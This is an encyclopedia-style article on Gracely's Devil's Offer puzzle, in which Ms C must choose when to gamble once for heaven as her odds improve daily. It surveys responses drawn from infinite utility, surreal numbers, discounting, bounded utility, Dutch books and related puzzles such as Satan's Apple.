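# The Devil's Offer: Gracely's puzzle about when to gamble for heaven

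## Gracely's puzzle and the argument for waiting

The Devil's Offer is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how people should choose when outcomes are uncertain. Edward J. Gracely published it in 1988 in "Playing Games With Eternity", a one-page note in the philosophy journal *Analysis*. A woman in hell, Ms C, may gamble once for a place in heaven, and her odds improve each day she waits. Each day she seems to have good reason to wait another day, but if she always waits, she never gambles and never leaves hell.

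The puzzle is one of a family of problems in which familiar rules for choosing give strange results when infinite quantities are involved. Here, both the joy of heaven and the number of days on which Ms C may play are infinite. Much of the disagreement about the puzzle is over which of these causes the strange results.

### Utility and expected value

Decision theorists assign each outcome a utility, a number that measures how good it is for the person choosing. To evaluate an option, they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The sum is the option's expected value, or its expected utility when the values are utilities. The standard rule is to choose the option with the largest sum.

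Suppose a man may enter a prize draw once, on any day he likes. Winning has a utility of 100 for him and losing has a utility of 0. His chance of winning is 1/2 today, 2/3 tomorrow, 3/4 the day after and 4/5 the day after that, but each day he waits takes 10 off his utility. If he enters today, his expected utility is 1/2 × 100, or 50. If he enters tomorrow, it is 2/3 × 100 minus 10, or about 56.7. It falls to 55 on the third day and 50 on the fourth, so he should enter tomorrow. Each day of waiting improves his odds by less than the day before but still takes off 10, so he should eventually stop waiting.

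Ms C has the same odds as this man, but she is playing for a different prize.

### Ms C's game

The website Futility Closet's *The Devil's Game* summarises Gracely's note and quotes its closing words. If Ms C plays on her first day in hell, she has a 1/2 chance of winning. If she plays on the second day, the chance is 2/3, "and so on", so the chance on day n is n/(n + 1). She goes to heaven if she wins and stays in hell forever if she loses. The puzzle assumes that she knows the odds and that the devil will honour them.

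She is choosing among plans, each a complete rule for what to do on every day. The plan "play on day n" brings n − 1 days of torment, followed by an n/(n + 1) chance of heaven forever and a 1/(n + 1) chance of hell forever. There is one such plan for every day, plus the plan "never play", which brings hell for certain.

Her risk of losing shrinks slowly and never reaches zero. It is one in ten on day 9 and one in a hundred on day 99. She would have to wait until day 999,999, more than 2,700 years after her arrival, for it to fall to one in a million.

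The benefit of one extra day shrinks much faster. Waiting from day n to day n + 1 raises her chance by 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). On the first day, that raises it by 1/6, from 1/2 to 2/3. On day 365 her chance is 365/366, about 0.997268, and one more day adds only about 0.000007. For the man in the prize draw, that improvement would be worth less than a thousandth of a unit, and he would give up 10 units to get it, so he would have stopped waiting long before then.

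The result is different for Ms C because heaven is an infinite joy. Infinity multiplied by 0.000007 is still infinity, while an extra day in hell presumably contains only a finite amount of torment. By this reasoning, the benefit of waiting exceeds the harm on day 365, and also on day 10,000 and day 10 billion, because the reasoning doesn't depend on the date.

In the passage Futility Closet quotes, Gracely granted that the logic "might suggest" that Ms C should wait forever, but held that "clearly such a strategy would be self-defeating". It makes no sense to stay in a place forever to improve one's chances of leaving it. He closed by asking what she should do, but he does not answer in that passage.

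### The argument in six steps

It helps to separate the reasoning into parts, since a critic may accept some of them and reject others.

1. Waiting one more day costs Ms C a finite amount of torment.
2. Waiting one more day raises her chance of heaven.
3. Any rise in the chance of an infinite good, however small, outweighs any finite cost.
4. So, on every day, playing tomorrow is better than playing today.
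5. If so, she should wait every day.
6. But if she waits every day she never plays, and never playing is worse than playing on any day at all.

Step 1 is partly a stipulation that a day in hell, however dreadful, contains only finite suffering. If the suffering were infinite, both sides of the comparison would be infinite, and it would favour delay less clearly. Waiting another day also adds to her suffering only if she would have won by playing today, since a loser spends the day in hell anyway. After a year of waiting, that qualification hardly matters, because she would almost certainly have won.

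Step 2 is simple arithmetic. Her chance of winning improves every day, but the improvements still to come add up to very little. After day 365, she can gain no more than 1/366 in total, however long she waits.

Step 3 separates her from the man in the prize draw. If heaven were a finite good, worth some fixed multiple of a day's torment, she should wait on day 365 only if that multiple were more than about 134,000. By day 3,650, it would have to exceed 13 million. The required multiple eventually exceeds the value of any finite prize, and from then on she should stop waiting, but it never exceeds the value of an infinite one. Whether a sensible theory of choice would treat infinite goods this way is open to dispute.

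Given the first three steps, step 4 follows for each day separately, but it compares only two plans at a time, playing today and playing tomorrow. Step 5 turns this endless series of comparisons into advice about Ms C's whole future, and it needs as much scrutiny as the arithmetic of infinity. The step looks small, because if she ought to wait every day, it is hard to see on which day she ought to do anything else. But *Deciding and time*, a 2014 paper on the puzzle, reports that various authors have found the reasoning in similar problems invalid.

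Step 6 is the least controversial. A person who never plays is in hell forever, as is a person who plays and loses. Ms C therefore can't end up worse off by playing than by never playing. Even on the first day, when the odds are worst, playing gives her a one-in-two chance of heaven instead of none. *Deciding and time* (2014) describes endless postponement as "the least desirable outcome", and she reaches it through a series of decisions that each looked like an improvement.

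Gracely's puzzle differs from Pascal's Wager, though it may remind religious readers of it. Pascal gave prudential reasons to believe in a God who may not exist, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* explains, while Ms C knows that heaven can be won and must decide only when to try. Gracely's puzzle also differs from the growing-risk puzzle, which Beckstead and Thomas discuss in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. In that puzzle, the devil repeatedly offers a much longer life, each time at a slightly higher risk of getting nothing.

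### How the puzzle travelled

Five years before Gracely, the philosopher John Pollock described a similar puzzle about EverBetter wine, which improves every day it stays in the bottle, so an owner who lives forever never has a reason to open it. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) list both the wine and the Devil's Offer as related to their own puzzle, about a man who keeps accepting another day in hell in exchange for two more days in heaven later. They also cite a more realistic case from Landesman's *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?* (1995), in which altruists who want to do as much good as possible face an infinite series of ever-better options with no best one. Neither the wine nor the charity case needs an infinite prize for the options to keep improving.

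Roy Sorensen took up the theme in his 1994 essay "Infinite Decision Theory". Some philosophers respond to such puzzles by banning infinite utilities, but Sorensen disagreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* cites his essay among arguments for giving infinity a place in decision theory.

The puzzle reached a wider public through blogs in November 2003, but without its author's name. In *Gambling with the devil*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, Bertram (2003) recounted a version he had heard over dinner the night before. He was not sure who had devised it and could only point to a reference in a paper by Sorensen. In this version, if the prisoner plays on day n, the devil tosses a fair coin n times, and a single head frees the prisoner. The prisoner may still play only once. He loses only if every toss lands tails, so his chance of escape is 1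 − 1/2^n.

These odds climb far more steeply than Gracely's, as a comparison of a few days makes clear.

| Day of play | Chance of winning, Gracely's version | Gain from one more day | Chance of winning, coin-toss version | Gain from one more day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.083 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.024 | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.0076 | 0.999 | 0.0005 |
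| 20 | 0.95 | 0.0022 | 0.999999 | 0.0000005 |

With the coin, the prisoner needs only 20 days to bring the risk of losing below one in a million. The six steps still apply, because his chance of winning rises every day and never reaches certainty. If any rise in the chance of an infinite good is worth a day's torment, he should wait for day 21 as well.

Bertram's post drew more than ninety comments. Jonathan Ichikawa soon set out the argument that the prisoner should wait every day, because another day adds a finite amount of torture and raises the probability of an infinite good. He was sure the argument was bad but could not find the mistake. He thought he would last about five days himself, which leaves a risk of one in 32, and did not claim that this was rational. Another reader guessed thirty days. Bertram suggested twenty for himself, adding that he was not a fully rational agent. A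 reader signing as Ayjay thought it more interesting to ask what people in unimaginable agony would actually do, and wondered how many would take the first toss.

Other commenters questioned the details of the story. They pointed out that the devil is a liar and that there may be no fair coins in hell. Some thought that a prisoner who waits at least keeps his hope, which would make the waiting bearable. These objections are reasonable, but they change the problem, which assumes that the offer is honest and that hope does not make hell easier to bear. Walt Pohl came closer to the point when he joked that the devil would make this offer only to a believer in rational choice theory, because anyone else might toss the coin and get out.

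The economist Tyler Cowen shared the puzzle with his readers in Marginal Revolution's *Choice theory and the devil* (2003). He had not worked through it formally, but he had a "sinking feeling" that the correct answer was to wait an extremely long time, perhaps forever. A reply on the blog Agoraphilia (2003) calculated the answer for someone who discounts the future, giving less weight to days that are further off. Even if each day counts for 0.9999 as much as the day before, that person should take the coin toss on day 13. The blogger was surprised to find that the severity of the torment did not affect the date.

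## Is one more day in hell always worth it?

The ordinary arithmetic of infinity does not support step 3, the claim that any increase in the chance of an infinite good outweighs any finite loss, even though the claim sounds like a simple fact about infinity.

### What plain infinity gives

The usual way to calculate with infinity is to add two values, ∞ and −∞, to the ordinary numbers. Multiplying ∞ by any positive number, or adding or subtracting any finite number, still gives ∞. Suppose heaven is worth ∞ to Ms C and eternal hell counts as 0. If she plays on day 1, her expected value is 1/2 × ∞, which is ∞. If she plays on day 99, it is 0.99 × ∞ minus 98 days of torment, which is also ∞. The two plans tie, and only never playing is worse, so she has no reason to wait for better odds or to avoid the 98 days of torment.

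The argument for waiting avoided this tie by multiplying infinity by the improvement in her chance. This shortcut works for a finite prize because the improvement times the prize equals the difference between the two plans' expected values. It fails for an infinite prize because that difference is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

Eternal hell is hardly worth 0, though. If every day there is equally bad, an eternity of them adds up to −∞, and then even a single plan has no expected value. *Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio 2020) illustrates the problem with three gambles between an infinite good and an infinite evil: a fair coin flip, a gamble with odds of 9 to 1 in the player's favour, and one with odds of 9 to 1 against. Leaving aside the days already spent in hell, the fair flip is Ms C's gamble on day 1 and the favourable one is her gamble on day 9. Anyone would prefer the favourable gamble,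 but the sum for each is ∞ − ∞, so maximising expected value cannot rank them.

### Restoring the preference for better odds

The same difficulty arises in Pascal's Wager. In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, Hajek (2003) objected that a person could flip a coin to decide whether to wager for God. A 50% chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so the coin flip would be as good as wagering outright.

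George Schlesinger had already proposed a tie-breaking rule in 1994. When the expected values are infinite, he wrote, "the criterion for choosing the outcome to bet on is its probability", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. By this rule Ms C should prefer each day to the one before. As worded, the rule does not cover the case in which eternal hell is worth −∞, because the expected values are then undefined. Joshua Golding's version, from the same year, covers that case. He held that the rational choice is the option with the best chance of the infinite value, whatever finite values are at stake. This is almost exactly step 3, but Golding's principle assumes what the argument for waiting needs to prove. Sorensen complained that Schlesinger's rule was ad hoc.

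Bartha's *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (2007) supplied a foundation for the rule. Bartha measures how good one outcome is relative to another, starting from a third outcome that is no better than either, rather than giving heaven a number of its own. Suppose the starting point is an ordinary dull day. Heaven is infinitely good relative to a holiday if a person would give up the holiday for any chance of heaven, however small, knowing that if they lose they get the dull day.

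For Ms C, the natural starting point is hell forever, and the best outcome is heaven at once. Suppose she would never accept any additional risk of hell forever to avoid a finite period of torment. Then heaven at once and heaven after a thousand days of torment both have a relative value of 1, while hell forever has 0. The expected relative value of playing on day n is her chance of winning, n/(n + 1), so playing later is better than playing earlier. Bartha therefore judged Schlesinger's response to the Wager "essentially correct".

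This justifies step 3 only for people who already accept it. Bartha defines infinite value by a person's preferences between gambles, so heaven's infinite value cannot be her reason for having those preferences. He acknowledged that Pascal's argument would not persuade someone who lacked them. He also proved his test only for finitely many options, which is enough to compare any two days but not to choose among all of Ms C's days at once.

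Chen and Rubio instead use the surreal numbers, a system devised by the mathematician John Conway in which infinite numbers follow the familiar rules of arithmetic. One such number is ω (omega). Half of ω is less than ω, ω − 1 is slightly less than ω, and ω − ω is 0. If heaven is worth ω and hell forever is worth −ω, the fair flip is worth 0, the favourable gamble 0.8ω and the unfavourable one −0.8ω, which matches the common-sense ranking.

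If each day of torment before heaven takes c off the value of winning, playing on day 1 is worth 0 to Ms C and playing on day 2 is worth ω/3 − 2c/3. Waiting from day n to day n + 1 adds 2ω/((n + 1)(n + 2)) and subtracts slightly less than c. On day 365, waiting another day adds about 0.000015ω, which is still greater than any finite loss. Only an infinitesimal improvement in her chance of winning, such as 1/ω, might be too small to justify another day, and the improvement is not infinitesimal on any day she can reach.

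The surreal calculation is better than the other two in one respect, because the torment still lowers the total. Hajek objected to surreal values as a reading of Pascal, since salvation is supposed to be the best possible thing and ω + 1 is larger than ω. But distinguishing between infinite values is an advantage in Ms C's case, because she would surely rather reach heaven today than after a million years of torment, and plain infinity cannot represent that preference.

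With surreal values, one more day in hell is always worth it only if heaven is infinitely good *relative to a day in hell*. Jennifer Kleiman, a reader of Bertram's post, supposed that every day in hell might be infinitely bad and concluded that the prisoner should play on the first day. But the answer depends on the ratio of heaven's value to the badness of a day in hell. If a day of torment had a value of minus one millionth of ω, Ms C would wait a long time and then stop, just as she would for a large finite prize.

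### Would any risk be too great?

These repairs show that a person can accept step 3 without contradicting herself. Whether she should accept it depends largely on continuity, an axiom of standard decision theory. If someone prefers X to Y and Y to Z, the axiom requires that some gamble between X and Z be exactly as good for her as Y. Let X be heaven now, Y heaven after one more day of torment, and Z hell forever. Continuity then implies that Ms C would accept some risk of hell forever, perhaps one in a trillion, to avoid the extra day. Someone who accepts step 3 has to say that any such risk, however small, is too much.

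People take tiny risks of death to save a few minutes, for instance when they cross a busy road, which makes continuity plausible in ordinary life. But eternal hell is much worse than death, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hájek has argued elsewhere that rationality does not require continuity.

Two of Bertram's readers disagreed on the same point. One, signing as Bill, argued that infinite utility is a contradiction because it violates the axiom. The other, chrismn, replied that the preferences were consistent but strange. He thought that someone who would take no risk of hell for any lesser gain cares only about avoiding hell. Such a person could assign 1 to getting to heaven eventually and 0 to staying in hell forever, the same numbers Bartha's method produces. Bill could not see why he should be indifferent between one day of hell before heaven and two.

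### If heaven had a finite value

Suppose winning is worth a finite amount H more to Ms C than losing, and a day's torment makes her worse off by c. On day n, waiting another day raises her chance of winning by 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), so waiting is worth H/((n + 1)(n + 2)). She should wait only while this exceeds c. If H is a million times c, waiting on day 998 is worth about 1.001c, so she waits. On day 999 it is worth about 0.999c, so she plays. By then she has been in hell for nearly three years, and she still has a one-in-a-thousand chance of staying there.

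With the coin-toss odds, waiting on day n is worth H/2^(n+1). At the same stakes, she waits on day 18, when waiting is worth about 1.9c, and plays on day 19, when it is worth less than c.

| Value of winning, in days of torment | Day of play, Gracely's odds | Risk of losing | Day of play, coin-toss odds | Risk of losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 1 in 10 | 6 | 1 in 64 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 1 in 100 | 13 | 1 in 8,192 |
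| 1 million | 999 | 1 in 1,000 | 19 | 1 in 524,288 |
| 1 trillion | 999,999 | 1 in 1 million | 39 | about 1 in 550 billion |

Under Gracely's odds, the waiting time grows roughly with the square root of the stakes, so she waits about ten times as long for a prize a hundred times as valuable. With the coin, the same increase in the prize adds only six or seven days to her wait.

Running the same calculation backwards shows how much Bertram and his readers would have to value escape for their guesses to be right. Ichikawa's five days would be right for someone who valued escape at between 32 and 64 days of torment, which is very little for an eternity. Bertram's own guess of twenty days implies a value of between one and two million days, and the guess of thirty days from another reader implies between one and two billion.

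A finite H gives a definite answer, but heaven and hell last forever in this puzzle, so H cannot be finite if each day there is worth the same as the one before.

### Discounting the days to come

Discounting the future is one way to make an eternity worth a finite amount. Suppose a day in heaven is worth +1 and a day in hell −1, and each day of delay multiplies that value by a discount factor d, slightly below 1. If d is 0.999, a day one year from now counts about 0.69 times as much as today, and a day ten years from now about 0.026 times as much. The series 1 + d + d² + … adds up to 1/(1 − d), which is 1,000, so heaven forever is worth 1,000 and hell forever −1,000.

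Winning today instead of staying in hell forever is worth the difference between these totals, and winning tomorrow is worth d times as much, because heaven starts a day later. Ms C should wait if the better odds make up for that reduction:

d × (n + 1)/(n + 2) > n/(n + 1)

This simplifies to n + 1 < 1/√(1 − d). For d = 0.999 the right-hand side is about 31.6, so she waits on day 30 and plays on day 31, with a 31/32 chance of winning. The values of heaven and hell cancel out, so the decision depends only on her patience. This is why the Agoraphilia blogger found that the severity of the torment made no difference. At d = 0.9999 day 99 is as good as day 100, and as d approaches 1 her waiting time grows without limit.

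Bertram asked what could justify the discounting. People on earth have reason to discount distant events because they may not live to experience them. But unless the prisoner escapes, his pain is as certain in the remote future as it is today. One of Bertram's readers had suggested that it is prudent to discount heavily in any dealings with the devil, and another, Nicholas Weininger, had imagined a prisoner who got used to the torment a little more each day. Either suggestion would produce a stopping day, but both change the original puzzle.

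The philosopher Brian Weatherson had a stronger objection. If discounting makes an eternity in hell only finitely bad, then everything after some distant day must count for less than the next minute there. A person who discounts this way would accept endless torment from that day on to avoid one minute of torment now, which Weatherson called "simply absurd".

The calculation supports his point. With d = 0.999, that distant day arrives in a little under 39 years, and Ms C would rather be tormented forever from then on than suffer for one minute today. If she were more patient, the day would come later, but it would still come for any constant discount factor below 1. Discounting determines when she should play by giving almost all of eternity very little weight, and the puzzle provides no reason to do that.

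### A ceiling on utility

A more general reply is that a rational person's utility must be bounded, with a ceiling that no outcome exceeds and a floor that none falls below. She might still always prefer more of a good. Neel Krishnaswami, another of Bertram's readers, gave the example of a utility of 1 − 1/y for an amount y of some good. This utility is 0.9 for 10 units and 0.99 for 100, and it keeps rising as y grows but never reaches 1.

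Weatherson pointed out that his objection applies here too if the badness of a long stay in hell is the sum of the badness of its parts. A defender of bounded utility can avoid the objection by judging whole lives, without giving each minute a fixed share of the total.

A bound makes H finite, but it doesn't guarantee a finite day on which a rational person takes the offer, although Krishnaswami thought it would. The harm of waiting another day can shrink too. Chrismn's scale, for example, is bounded above and below, with 1 for reaching heaven eventually and 0 for never reaching it. A finite stretch of torment makes no difference on that scale, so every improvement in the odds is worth another day. The bound makes a rational person stop waiting only if long torment before heaven also counts for enough.

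The sociologist Kieran Healy objected that the bound was arbitrary because its only purpose was to avoid puzzles like this one. Krishnaswami replied that a utility scale can be squeezed into a finite range without changing which outcomes a person prefers. That is true when the outcomes are certain, but squeezing the scale can change which gambles the person prefers. As Bartha explains, a scale that represents someone's preferences between gambles can be changed only in its zero point and unit. Squeezing the top of the scale reduces the risks the person would take for very large prizes, which are the risks in dispute.

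Vann McGee's "An Airtight Dutch Book" (1999) gives an independent argument for a bound by showing how to exploit a person whose utility has no upper limit. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them all, even though each may look favourable. Arntzenius and colleagues retell McGee's version with a fair coin tossed until it lands tails. Suppose every dollar has the same utility for the player, however many she has.

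| Bet | She loses | She wins | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $9 if it first comes on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if tails first comes on toss 2 | $21 if it first comes on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 if tails first comes on toss 3 | $45 if it first comes on toss 4 | $0.0625 |

A bet is void in any other case. The chance that tails never comes is zero, so the first bet is good. In each later bet she is half as likely to win as to lose, but the prize is more than twice the loss. The series continues this way forever, and every bet in it has a positive expected value.

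If she accepts all the bets, she always loses a dollar. If tails comes up on toss 1, she wins $3 on the first bet and loses $4 on the second. If it comes up on toss 2, she wins $9 and loses $10, and on toss 3 she wins $21 and loses $22. Yet the expected values of the separate bets add up to a gain of $2.

The trick depends on prizes that keep growing in value. The post *Trust in Bayes* restates it in units of utility, so it applies to anyone whose utility is unbounded, whether she cares about money or something else. Suppose no prize could be worth more than 1,000 units to the player. The ninth bet, with its possible loss of 766, would need a prize of 1,533, so even the best available prize would give it a negative expected value. She would decline it, keep the first eight bets and have a real chance of winning 765 units on toss 8. The general reason, according to a commenter on the post,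 is that with bounded utilities the expected value of a whole series of bets equals the sum of their separate expected values.

McGee nevertheless thought there could be good reason to have an unbounded utility scale. In a passage that Healy quotes, McGee says he is sure there is no afterlife, but not with a probability of exactly one. He would give up a single licorice jellybean if that guaranteed him boundless bliss should there be an afterlife. He concluded that even his slight belief in an afterlife was enough to extend his utility scale to infinity.

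The jellybean trade alone does not prove that McGee's scale is unbounded. If his chance of an afterlife is one in a billion, the trade shows only that the bliss is worth more than a billion jellybeans, which is a finite amount. His scale is unbounded only if he would accept similar trades however small the chance became. Arntzenius and colleagues describe a man with such preferences, whom they call Methuselah. For any chance above zero, some number of extra years of life would make him prefer that chance to a guaranteed dollar. No bounded scale can represent his preferences, which they consider perfectly coherent.

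They therefore do not accept that McGee's bets force a rational person to have bounded utility. They also show that a bound would not remove the oddity. If each bet is divided among many people, with each risking one dollar for a prize of more than two, then everyone has a good bet, even someone with bounded utility, and the bookmaker is still certain to gain a dollar from the group. They think the mistake is to assume that someone who finds each bet in an infinite series favourable must also find the whole series favourable.

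## Why waiting every day does not follow

Suppose Ms C accepts step 3, so that any rise in her chance of heaven is worth any finite amount of torment. Then step 4 holds too, and on every day playing tomorrow is better than playing today. It still does not follow that she should wait every day. The argument fails whether she settles her whole future in one decision or decides afresh each day, but for different reasons.

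### Choosing a whole plan at once

Suppose the devil makes Ms C write down the day on which she will play, or the word "never", and she cannot change her answer afterwards. Each day is a better choice than the day before it, so no day is best, but "never" is worse than all of them.

Someone who moves from step 4 to step 5 rules out each day because the next one is better, which leaves only "never". But if a plan is ruled out whenever a better one exists, "never" should be ruled out too, because it is worse than every other plan. Ruling out inferior options is a good way to find the best one only when a best one exists.

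John Pollock's EverBetter wine, the subject of Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, has the same structure. Suppose a bottle opened on day n gives n/(n + 1) units of pleasure and a bottle never opened gives none. The owner's options rank in the same order as Ms C's, although there is no gamble and no bottle is worth more than one unit. A ceiling on utility does not solve the owner's problem, because waiting another day has no drawback.

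In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) call this kind of problem discontinuity at infinity. The choices in a sequence keep getting better, but the choice they converge to is far worse than the sequence would lead one to expect. "Play on day 100" agrees with "never play" for 99 days, and "play on day 1,000,000" agrees with it for 999,999 days. The later the day, the longer the agreement lasts, so the plans converge to "never play". The chance of heaven rises from 0.99 to 0.999999 and on towards 1 as the day gets later, but it is 0 for "never play".

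Arntzenius and colleagues describe a similar jump, adapting a puzzle from Barrett and Arntzenius's *An Infinite Decision Puzzle*. At 12:00 a bank offers a man ten numbered roubles on condition that he burns the lowest-numbered rouble he holds. It repeats the offer at 12:30, at 12:45 and so on, making infinitely many offers before 1:00. Each offer adds nine roubles to his pile, so he accepts them all. At 1:00 he has nothing, because he burned rouble 1 at the first offer, rouble 2 at the second, and so on for every rouble.

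Arntzenius and colleagues think that when no option is best, as when Ms C fills in the form, the question "What should I do?" has no single answer. The options can still be ranked. If God lets people live for any finite time they choose, someone who asks for two years acts better than someone who asks for one. If the value of a longer life has a ceiling, they add a vague guideline, to pick a very large number and so come very close to the ceiling. Without a ceiling, even that guideline needs an arbitrary threshold.

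Ms C's chance of heaven does have a ceiling, so the guideline applies to her if that chance is all that matters. If she writes "day 999", her chance is within a thousandth of certainty. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, adopts a similar rule that when no option is best, a person may choose any option within some tiny distance of the ceiling. If that distance is one thousandth, Ms C may write 999 or any larger number, but not "never".

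She would have no reason to choose 999 over 1,000. Arntzenius and colleagues are not troubled by this, since even a donkey between two equally attractive bales of hay will eat one rather than starve. Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, instead suggests that such cases are rational dilemmas, in which no option is worthy of choice.

Kowalczyk makes an exception when the possible outcomes really do converge to the limiting outcome but the person still ranks that outcome far below them. He then blames the person's preferences. This could apply to Ms C. On any given date, every plan to play after that date has her in hell, so the later she plans to play, the more closely her future resembles hell forever, yet the higher she ranks it. On this view, the fault lies in her willingness to give up any number of days in heaven for any improvement in her odds (step 3). But someone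 who compares the futures by their chance of heaven will see that chance drop suddenly at the limit, and will find no convergence that could count against her.

### Choosing day by day

In Gracely's puzzle, Ms C decides each day whether to play or wait, so she never has to commit to a day in advance. This makes a guideline such as "choose a large number" hard to apply, because on every day there are still larger numbers ahead.

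The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty for theories that require only a good enough result. If producing some amount of value now is good enough, postponing is good enough too, since someone who postpones can produce even more later. Such a theory permits postponement every time. The encyclopedia suggests that the only solution is probably to choose among whole strategies and then follow the chosen one. Ms C would still need a reason to follow her strategy when the chosen day came.

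Arntzenius and colleagues begin their treatment of repeated choices with a puzzle called Trumped. Donald Trump arrives in purgatory, and God offers him two days in heaven if he first spends a day in hell, after which he will return to purgatory forever. A day in heaven is as pleasant as a day in hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. The next evening God offers him two more days in heaven for one more day in hell, and he accepts again. After ten deals he has spent ten days in hell and earned twenty in heaven, so he would come out well ahead if he stopped there. But God makes the same offer every evening and Trump always accepts, so he spends eternity in hell.

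Nothing in this story is uncertain, and no single deal has an infinite reward, so the trouble cannot come from step 3. Arntzenius and colleagues trace it to Trump's failure to consider which later deals he will accept. A deal that would be good on its own can be worthless when combined with the others. Arntzenius and colleagues also note that the story leaves out facts he would need, such as whether God will make another offer if he declines one.

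The Satan's Apple puzzle was devised to show that a person who looks ahead can fall into the same trap. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. She wants above all to stay, and then to have as much apple as possible. In Meacham's version, the first piece is half the apple, the next a quarter, and so on. Each piece is worth its size to her, and expulsion lowers her total by 10 units. She ends with 0 if she refuses every piece and −9 if she takes them all.

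Satan asks Eve to consider the first piece alone. If she takes only finitely many of the others, she can take this one too and still stay in the Garden. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will have to leave whether or not she takes this one. Either way, she does better by taking it. The same is true of every other piece, so she takes them all and has to leave the Garden.

If Eve has to decide about all the pieces at once, Satan's argument fails for the same reason as the argument about Ms C's form. Arntzenius and colleagues compare her with someone choosing clothes for a party, whose green trousers go better with every combination of shoes, socks and shirt than any other trousers do. This person has finitely many outfits, so one must be at least as good as all the rest, and it will include the green trousers. Eve has infinitely many combinations of pieces and no best one, so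 she need not take a piece merely because taking it is better whatever else she takes.

When the offers come one at a time, Arntzenius and colleagues reach a harsher conclusion. Suppose Eve cannot commit now to her later choices, and is sure that her choice about one piece will not influence the others. Then each piece is pure gain, and rationality requires her to take every one, even though she will lose Eden. Planning to stop after a million pieces would not save her, because she would then have a compelling reason to take one more.

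To make this easier to accept, they imagine infinitely many advisers deciding for Eve in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 cares only about Eve and cannot affect what the others decide, so he should recommend taking piece 37. Every other adviser should do the same with his own piece.

Arntzenius and colleagues deny that Eve's choices could be rational one by one but irrational as a series. They argue that people face particular decisions at particular times, so a norm that applied only to the whole series could never move anyone to act. If each of Eve's choices is rational, they hold, she cannot be criticized as irrational. She suffers because she cannot bind herself, which they don't count as a failure of rationality.

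### How Ms C's position differs from Eve's

*Deciding and time* argues that this analysis can be adapted to the Devil's Offer, so that standard decision theory can handle Gracely's puzzle too. But the two cases differ in an important way, because taking a piece of apple is better for Eve whatever she does later, while waiting is better for Ms C only if she will play later.

| What Ms C will do if she waits | Chance of heaven if she plays on day 9 | Chance of heaven if she waits |
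|---|---|---|
| Play on day 10 | 9/10 | 10/11 |
| Play on day 99 | 9/10 | 99/100 |
| Never play | 9/10 | 0 |

Step 4 compares playing today with playing tomorrow. But on day 9 Ms C can only play or wait, and waiting leads to playing tomorrow only if she will in fact play then. Step 5 does not account for this difference between waiting and playing tomorrow.

If Ms C can predict her own choices, the rules of the game and step 3 imply that she should play today if and only if she would never play later. If she will play on some later day, waiting gives her a better chance of heaven in exchange for a finite number of extra days in hell, so she should wait. If she will never play later, waiting means she stays in hell forever, so she should play now.

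The advice to wait every day is self-defeating. If she is going to wait every day, she can predict on day 1 that she will never play, so she should play at once.

Now suppose she is going to play on day 100, and would never play if she let that day pass. Playing on day 100 then seems right. But if she let it pass, she should play on day 101, because she would not play on any later day. Knowing this, she should wait on day 100. The same reasoning rules out playing on any other fixed date. Being ready to play on any day from day 100 onwards would not help either, because on day 100 she could rely on herself to play on day 101, and so should wait.

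So whatever plan Ms C expects to follow, there is some day on which she should depart from it. Yablo's paradox has the same pattern. It consists of an endless list of sentences, each stating that all the later ones are untrue, and there is no consistent way to decide which of them are true. The same problem arises in deciding on which days Ms C should play.

A deadline would solve the problem. If the devil withdrew the offer after day 1,000, Ms C would play on that day, since she would otherwise have no chance of winning, and her probability of winning would be 1,000/1,001. Knowing this, she would wait on day 999 and on every earlier day. A later deadline would improve her odds further, but without a deadline there is no last day from which to reason backward.

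*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) proves a result close to the first part of this derivation. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves people paying for something they could have kept for free. In Gustafsson's infinite version, an exploiter offers a woman more and more money in an endless series of trades. She can keep her gains by turning down the next offer, but if she accepts every offer, she must return all the money and pay a little extra. If rationality required her to accept every trade, she could predict at the first offer that accepting would end in a loss, so she should refuse. Rationality therefore cannot require her to accept them all.

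Gustafsson also argues that accepting every trade is not even permissible. He relies on a more cautious rule, which excludes an option if it could rationally lead to an outcome worse than any the alternative could rationally lead to.

Gustafsson presents his proof as an answer to Arntzenius and colleagues, who think that a person unable to bind herself may have to accept every offer. But their Eve can refuse one piece and still be offered the next, whereas in Gustafsson's case a refusal ends the series. His proof depends on the series ending this way, so it applies to Ms C, whose single gamble also ends the game, but not to the original Eve. Kowalczyk discusses a version of Satan's Apple in which the first refusal does end the offers, which puts Eve in much the same position as Ms C.

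The disagreement matters beyond these stories because philosophers use money pumps to show that certain preferences are irrational. Bartha, Barker and Hájek think that people in cases like Satan's Apple are open to exploitation even though their preferences have no obvious defect. They conclude that if no solution to these cases works, money-pump arguments are invalid. Gustafsson replies that people who look ahead can avoid exploitation even in an infinite series. They will still pass up a sure benefit, because wherever they stop they could have had more, but he does not count that as a sign of irrationality.

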